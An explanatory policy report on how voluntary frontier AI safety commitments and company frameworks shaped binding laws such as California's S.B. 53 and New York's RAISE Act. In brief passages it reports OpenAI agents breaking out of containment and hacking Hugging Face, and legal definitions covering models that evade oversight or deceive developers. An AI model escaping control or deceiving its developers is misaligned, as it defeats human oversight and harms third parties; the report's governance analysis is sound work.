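# How voluntary frontier AI safety commitments shape the binding laws that follow them

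## The commitments, the laws and the terms used to compare them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. The term usually also implies that the model could be dangerous. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The dangers cited most often are help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and systems that their developers can no longer control.

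Since 2023, companies that build frontier AI models have published promises about how they will test, secure and, if necessary, withhold them. No law required the first of these promises, but since 2025 legislators in California, New York and elsewhere have turned parts of them into legal duties. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and noted that most such risk management was still voluntary. People disagree about how the promises affected the laws. The promises may have given legislators material that companies had already tried out, or a reason to require less.

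Companies made the commitments partly because governments asked for them. Looking back on its own policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it also adopted the policy because dangerous capabilities might appear quickly, before anyone had written rules for them. It wanted the policy to bind its own staff and push competitors to publish something similar, and it hoped that such policies would become industry standards or inform later laws.

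### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

1. red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its faults;
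2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
7. do research on bias, privacy and other societal risks;
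8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

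The text includes no penalties and no inspector. A public promise can still have some legal weight in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving consumers, and a broken promise may count as deception. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also expected that the commitments might serve as a framework for later government action (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023).

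In October 2023, the UK government reported in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that it had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit. At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed them to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. Each company had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

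The White House list mostly named activities. The Seoul text added a stopping rule but let companies choose the thresholds at which it applies. Governments were to have input on the thresholds only "as appropriate", and companies could withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories by February 2025.

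### What the company frameworks contain

Three companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. In each one, the company promises to apply specific safeguards if a model can do a specific dangerous thing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defining levels 2 and 3 in detail and leaving level 4 and above largely undefined. The research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. The policy also requires it to publish Risk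 Reports, which outside experts review in some circumstances.

OpenAI (2023) first released its Preparedness Framework as a beta version. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in the biological and chemical category, for example, if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

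Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some of these. Tests give early warning that a model is approaching a level. A model that has reached a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind may count it in the model's favour that similar models are already publicly available.

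*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, includes an early comparison of three such policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment. They also expressed an intention to explore outside or board oversight, which falls well short of having that oversight. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both point out that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer adopts them. A single company's promise cannot bring that about.

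Companies have recently begun writing separate documents for the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to address California's statute and the EU's code of practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Only the Frontier Governance Framework relies on legal thresholds of computing power. A company's "safety framework" in late 2026 may therefore be a voluntary commitment, a legal filing, or a combination of the two.

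### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The dates of most public measures below come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and *What is California's AI safety law?*, by Brookings. The dates of the companies' documents come from the companies' own pages.

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies accept the White House commitments.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
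- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the beta Preparedness Framework.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies accept the Seoul commitments.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill.
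- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI models.
- July 2025: Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs S.B. 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- December 2025: President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws.
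- 24 February 2026: Anthropic releases version 3.0 of its policy.
- March 2026: The White House recommends a federal law that overrides state AI laws.
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework.
- June 2026: An executive order creates a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
- June 2026: Illinois has approved S.B. 315; Michigan H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts S. 2630 are pending.
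- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI places a model, Astra, at a Critical threshold for the first time.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases during training.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI proposes shared safety standards for AI developers.

Voluntary promises continued after the laws arrived. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the August rewrite of those rules followed a security breach and signs that Astra was nearing a critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its November proposal, *People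 must remain in control of the future*, would have AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### How a promise can affect a law

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law required when the company made it. A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. For a small-scale example of what a legislature can do with either, suppose the restaurants in a town promise to keep their refrigerators below five degrees, and their trade association writes a hygiene manual.

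- *Codification* is writing the content of an existing voluntary practice into a binding law. The town council passes a bylaw that requires refrigerators below five degrees.
- *Incorporation by reference* makes a privately written standard binding by naming it and not reprinting it. The bylaw orders every restaurant to follow "the association's manual, 2024 edition".
- *Presumption of conformity* is a rule that whoever follows a listed standard meets the law unless someone shows otherwise. The bylaw demands a safe kitchen, and the inspector treats a kitchen that follows the manual as safe until evidence turns up that it isn't.
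- *Delegation* is a public authority letting a private body write rules that the authority then enforces. The council lets the association decide the hygiene rules and fines whoever breaks them.
- *Deference* is a duty on a regulator to rely on a voluntary standard unless it finds that standard inadequate or not followed. The inspector may not write a refrigerator rule until she has shown that the manual fails or that restaurants ignore it.
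- *Forestalling* is self-regulation that reduces the political demand for a law, so that the law is weaker, later or never passed. Diners hear about the promise and stop complaining, and the council drops the bylaw.
- *Federal preemption* is federal law overriding state law on the same subject. A national food act cancels the refrigerator rule of the state in which the town lies.

In the EU, a presumption of conformity normally rests on a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Federal preemption depends on whether the federal rule is a *floor*, which lets states require more, or a *ceiling*, which does not. If the national food act sets five degrees as a floor, a state may still demand three. An *independent verification organisation* is a government-licensed outside auditor that checks a developer's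 safety practices, as a licensed private inspector might check the kitchens.

The mechanisms differ most in who controls the rule afterwards. Once the council has codified five degrees, only the council can change that figure. Under delegation, the association can rewrite its manual next year and the new text binds everyone. A bylaw that names the 2024 edition stays with that edition until the council updates it. Codifying a vague promise produces a vague law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers, found commitments so loosely worded that outsiders had trouble telling whether companies had kept them.

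Economists say that self-regulation "preempts" legislation when it heads off a law politically, while American lawyers use the word for federal law overriding state law in court. "Forestalling" is the better name for the political effect, which needs no legal act and may leave no trace except the absence of a bill. Federal preemption needs a valid federal rule, and a court can read its text and decide how far it reaches. The two can also combine. Congress could write companies' voluntary practices into a federal statute and forbid states to require more, which would make those commitments the upper limit on what states can require.

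### Stronger or weaker than what?

One law can be stronger than another because it covers more developers or more kinds of harm, demands more of developers, punishes violations more heavily, requires outside checks, or arrives sooner. A law may be stronger in some of these ways and weaker in others. Arriving sooner is also not always better. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

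The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe the baseline needed to measure what the voluntary commitments did, which is the law California would have passed in 2025 without the White House list and the company frameworks. S.B. 53 can be compared with earlier measures, but those comparisons don't isolate the commitments' effect. It is clearly stronger than the voluntary promises that preceded it, since the state can now fine a large developer that violates the law. It is weaker than the vetoed S.B. 1047, which according to CSIS would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would also have put duties on suppliers of computing power.

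There is also no good comparison group of places without the voluntary commitments. The Seoul signatories included companies from the United States, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, so most places with a frontier developer had the commitments before they could legislate. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the 2023 promises together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Companies may promise most when they expect a law, in which case a law that follows a promise is weak evidence that the promise helped produce it. Federal policy also turned against AI regulation in 2025, which might by itself explain why later state bills required less than S.B. 1047 did.

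CSIS found that the most burdensome state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This fits equally well with the view that the frameworks made legislation possible by showing that companies could comply with it, and with the view that the frameworks marked the most that companies would accept and legislators stopped there. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar policies helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU code. The laws and the code do resemble those policies, but they would on either view, and Anthropic has an interest in the claim.

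Drafting histories help a little because they preserve stronger versions that legislators considered. Both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act at some stage required developers to use third-party evaluators, but CSIS records that both bills lost the requirement before they were signed, in New York's case after fierce opposition. The drafts show what legislators gave up, but not whether they would have kept the requirement if the companies had made no voluntary commitments.

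## Laws that make companies follow their own safety frameworks

California's S.B. 53 is the clearest case of codification in AI law because the legislature recorded in the bill that it was drawing on companies' voluntary practice. In finding 1(l) of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credits the major developers with having "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" and calls this an industry best practice. The legislature used this practice as evidence that developers can do these things, but chose to require them by law because, it found, not every developer reports consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

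This legislative finding establishes that the drafters knew about the company frameworks and deliberately built on them, which a resemblance between two documents can't establish. However, findings impose no duties, and the people who draft them want the bill to look reasonable.

The central duty is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Companies were already writing and publishing such documents, but the requirement to "comply with" them lets a state enforce them.

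### What California took from the Seoul commitments

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, added by S.B. 53, lists ten topics that a framework must cover. Most have a counterpart in the commitments that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in Seoul in May 2024. The table compares their content, but it can't prove that the statute drew on the commitments, because the statute doesn't cite them and the companies' own frameworks cover similar topics.

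| Topic in S.B. 53 | Counterpart in the Seoul commitments | Copied, added or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National, international and industry standards | Take best practice and international standards into account | Copied |
| 2. Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Thresholds at which risk becomes intolerable, with reasons, examples and some government input | Thresholds copied; reasons, examples and government input dropped |
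| 3. Mitigations based on the risk assessments | Mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds | Mitigations copied; the level they must reach dropped |
| 4. Review of assessments and mitigations when deciding on release or extensive internal use | Go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds, and otherwise stop | Review copied; stopping rule dropped |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Consider outside evaluations as appropriate; explain how outsiders take part, if they do | Copied |
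| 6. Revisiting and updating the framework | Announce changes publicly, with reasons | Copied; yearly review and a 30-day deadline added |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Security controls for unreleased weights | Copied |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | None | Added |
| 9. Internal governance | Internal accountability, assigned roles and sufficient resources | Governance copied; resources dropped |
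| 10. Risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight | Risk assessment across the life cycle, with no separate mention of internal use | Added |

The fourth row matters most because S.B. 53 leaves out the Seoul stopping rule. The law only requires a developer to describe how it reviews the evidence before a release. California can enforce a stopping rule that a company includes in its own framework, but the law doesn't impose one on a company that left it out.

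The law also binds developers who never made a voluntary commitment. Its framework duty applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

S.B. 53 covers a narrower set of harms than the Seoul text, which refers to "severe risks" and leaves each company to define them. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without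 meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

### From a published promise to a penalty

A developer must review its published framework at least once a year. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. Because the 30 days run from the change, the developer does not have to tell anyone outside the company beforehand.

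By the day it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that AI companies already publish with new models, satisfies this duty if it contains the required information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

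The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban on misstatements about risk management may be useful where a company, like OpenAI, keeps a voluntary framework alongside the one the law requires. The duty to comply may cover only the required framework, but a false claim about the voluntary one could still break the law.

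A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. By comparison, a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The law also has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a model that stays on sale for ninety days in breach of a framework produces one violation or many.

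The state has no inspectors for this law. The Attorney General would have to learn of a breach from the published documents, the press or an insider. The statute bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical incidents for reporting a violation, and it requires large developers to give those employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

### A developer raises its threshold

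Suppose a large developer's framework requires it to test each model on 100 tasks that a person trying to build a biological weapon would need help with, and not to release a model that solves more than 40 of them until a named set of safeguards is ready. The company finishes a model that solves 55 before the safeguards are ready. It then raises the threshold to 60 and releases the model.

Whether it has broken the law depends on the order of events and on what it tells people:

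- **It changes the rule, publishes, then releases.** The company adopts the new threshold on 1 May, posts the revised framework and a justification on 10 May, and releases the model on 20 May with a report that includes the score. It has broken no duty. Its justification could be that competitors' models score just as high.
- **It releases first and changes the rule afterwards.** The model goes out on 1 May, and the revision follows on 5 May. This is a breach, since the company was not complying with its framework on the day of release. Nothing in the statute makes a revision retroactive.
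- **It changes the rule, releases, then publishes.** The company adopts the new threshold internally on 1 May, releases the model on 2 May and publishes the revision on 25 May. It has met the 30-day deadline, yet for more than three weeks the public could read only the old rule. The Attorney General could argue that a developer must comply with the framework it has published. The company could answer that a 30-day allowance makes little sense if a change has no effect until publication. The text supports either reading.
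- **It never publishes the change.** After 30 days this is a breach, even if the release itself was lawful.
- **It reassures the public.** The company announces that the model "met all our safety thresholds" and leaves out that one of them has just moved. This may be a misleading statement about compliance, unless the company can show that it was made in good faith and was reasonable.

In the lawful version, the public gets the same model with the same safeguards missing, but the law lets outsiders see the old number, the new number and the company's reason. Customers, journalists and legislators can then respond, but the Attorney General can't use S.B. 53 to halt the release.

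Topic 6 requires the framework to describe how the company revises it, so a developer could limit its own freedom by writing in that any increase in a threshold needs a board vote and sixty days' public notice. Raising a threshold without those steps would then be a breach. But that developer would take on legal exposure that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids, which is a poor incentive to build into a safety law. The freedom to revise comes from the voluntary Seoul commitments, in which signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as long as they explained the changes publicly. California codified that right along with the commitments themselves.

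### Laws that set their own safety test

A legislature can instead decide for itself what counts as too dangerous. California tried this first with S.B. 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. A developer could not have avoided the ban by rewriting its own policy.

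The bill also covered auditors, CSIS notes, and it would have required cloud providers to check who their customers were. Critics objected to these customer checks, the shutdown requirement and new liability for harms caused by AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could "give the public a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies at least as well to S.B. 53, which he signed a year later. S.B. 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers.

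After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's final report came out in June 2025. In July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that S.B. 53 would expand into a transparency law based on the group's recommendations. Wiener had also written S.B. 1047, the vetoed bill. S.B. 53 therefore had at least two origins, the companies' frameworks and S.B. 1047, and the defeat of S.B. 1047 largely explains why the new law relies on disclosure.

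The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the state legislature in June 2025 and set its own standard for deploying models. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime on its own. Developers also had to write a safety protocol describing "reasonable" protections and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

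Under that text, raising its threshold does not protect the developer in the example. The Attorney General could ask a court to find that releasing, without the safeguards, a model that solves 55 of the 100 tasks was an unreasonable risk. The old threshold might even count against the company, as evidence of what it had recently thought prudent. The drawback is that the company could not have known in advance where a court would draw the line. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

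Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Assembly's version of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the operative article of the June text with California's structure. It also repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word.

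| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | California's S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on releases | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Whatever the developer's framework contains | Whatever the developer's framework contains |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and events such as failed controls or a model acting unprompted, if they show increased risk | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
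| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Court order against a violation | Available | Not provided in the act | Not provided for the framework duties |
| Power to write further rules | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Narrow: the state may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting |

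New York kept its 72-hour deadline but now applies it to a much shorter list of events. The important addition is the office, which can adopt rules "as needed" and consider further reporting and publication requirements, while California would generally have to pass another statute. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its costs. They also need its agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, a choice that California leaves to the company. It is doubtful that the office could use its powers to set a minimum safety threshold, since the act it implements contains none.

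Voluntary promises do not seem to have satisfied legislators in the two states, since both legislatures passed bills with their own safety test after the Seoul commitments. In each state the governor then resisted, and the law that survived was built on company frameworks. The frameworks may have helped by giving the governors a respectable alternative to the stronger bills. But industry opposition and federal hostility to state AI laws could have weakened the bills even without the frameworks.

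South Korea started from the same promises but legislated differently. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, and two of its companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the commitments. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty to address risks is worded much like the Seoul commitments, in which companies undertook to "identify, assess and manage risks".

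Unlike California's, the Korean duty doesn't depend on what a company has published, and the ministry specifies how developers must carry it out. A developer that raised its internal threshold would still be legally required to assess and mitigate the risk adequately. But the penalties are small, and lower than California's. The ministry can order a developer to correct a violation, and the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

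### Can a company comply by promising very little?

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts the law as a first step for a state but objects to it as a national model. The group's main complaint is that S.B. 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. On its reading, a company that considers the risks unimportant could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, and a company that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing an update. The group also argues that the statute would not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already in use.

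The first of these claims is slightly overstated. S.B. 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page stating that the company does none of these things is arguably not a framework, and courts must interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes. The Attorney General would have a decent case against an empty document but a poor one against a weak framework, with high thresholds and mild safeguards, which is the more likely problem. The point about updates is right, as the example of the raised threshold shows.

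Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It scored the law against ten governance principles, found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether regulation centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

Defenders of the law answer that nobody yet knows enough to write good minimum standards, and that published, enforceable promises are a way to learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, took this approach and called it "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their safety practices, makes them disclose those practices, and uses the results to write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie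 Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, defend S.B. 53 on these grounds but say it should not be the last word. Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie report, so this defence comes partly from one of the approach's designers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

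The reply is serious, but it depends on verification, and California enacted much less of that than its advisers wanted. The working group wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes that passage in criticizing the law. S.B. 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how involved those assessors were.

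Illinois has gone further. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 as the third state law of this kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the audits begin in January 2028 at the earliest, and that auditors must have access to the unredacted documents. The audits address much of the complaint about verification but do little about the lack of a required minimum. Auditors examine compliance with the law's framework requirements, and the company still chooses its thresholds, so a developer that had raised its threshold through the proper procedure could pass.

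S.B. 53 did poorly in an early test of whether it gathers evidence. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law's definition allows this because it counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York's June 2025 text would probably have covered the hack, since it included models acting on their own and failures of technical controls wherever these showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the March amendment replaced that definition with California's. Requiring death or injury before an incident counts is hard to defend if the purpose of a disclosure law is to learn from warnings.

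The defenders' other prediction, that a modest law would leave room for a stronger one, has held up better so far. On 7 December 2026 California lawmakers introduced a package that, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The shutdown plans resemble one of the most disputed parts of S.B. 1047. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker that would limit how much of their computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to self-improving AI. It would also require independently verified monthly safety reports.

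These are still bills and may be vetoed, as S.B. 1047 was. It is also hard to show that evidence gathered under S.B. 53 led to them. The state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027, and the Hugging Face hack became known without a mandatory report. Bonta's office enforces S.B. 53 and may have seen confidential material, but the public record does not show whether that influenced the bill.

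## How company frameworks fared before and after the laws

S.B. 53 largely lets each company decide what its framework contains, so the law protects the public only as far as companies promise enough and keep their promises. In 2025, one group of researchers looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises to the White House. Another assessed whether the companies' frameworks promised enough by comparing them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

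### Did companies do what they told the White House?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that joined the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights has three indicators, which cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met.

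The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had been a signatory for only about five months. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments. Companies did worst on model weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. With three indicators per company, the other five must have earned about eight of their fifteen possible points.

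A zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to say little about how they guard their weights. Some signatories hardly develop models. A point is only weak evidence that a company kept its promise, because it rests on the company's own description. The scores also can't show whether a company would have done the same things without the commitments.

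In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that its public assurances about monitoring and containing its models were misleading. The suit concerns later conduct, and no court has ruled on it, but the study's method could not have detected misleading assurances, so OpenAI's high score does not show that its assurances were accurate.

These results are stronger evidence for requiring disclosure than for any conclusion about the companies' honesty. S.B. 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, the area where Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence. But developers can redact details for security reasons, so outsiders may not learn much more than before.

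### Keeping a promise and promising enough

A company can follow its safety framework fully and still fail to prevent harm if the framework is too weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses how strong the frameworks are. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for this work among its staff.

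Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed. Seven had no role for internal audit.

The benchmark is demanding, and one of the researchers led its development. Scoring involves judgement, and the researchers credit companies for written commitments, whether or not the companies carry them out. A low score may therefore understate what a company does in practice. The score is still the relevant one for S.B. 53, because a state can enforce only what the framework contains.

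The most useful figure for legislators is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. That is three times the median, so a law that codifies the typical company's promises would require much less than one that codifies the best existing promise on each criterion. The figure doesn't prove that the stricter law would be practical, because combining all the best practices might cost more than any one company has been willing to pay. But it does make it harder to argue that any individual requirement is premature.

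### What companies changed

The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. The main revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI are listed below, with dates and reasons taken from the companies' own policies and change logs.

| Revision | Removed or loosened | Added | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Automatic stricter safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive unaided; tests every three months | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; tests every six months | Early self-copying ability doesn't justify those safeguards; frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
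| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | A promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion as a tracked risk | A clause on releases by rivals | Other policies cover persuasion; a rival's release can raise the risk regardless |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Protection of level 3 models against sophisticated insiders | None | The relevant dangers depend little on theft by insiders |
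| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause if safeguards fall short | Public safety goals, Risk Reports and some outside review | Ambiguous tests, weak regulation, and safeguards that no company can achieve alone |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Access to fully unredacted Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff | Disclosure of each redaction; power for a company trust to request outside reviews | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

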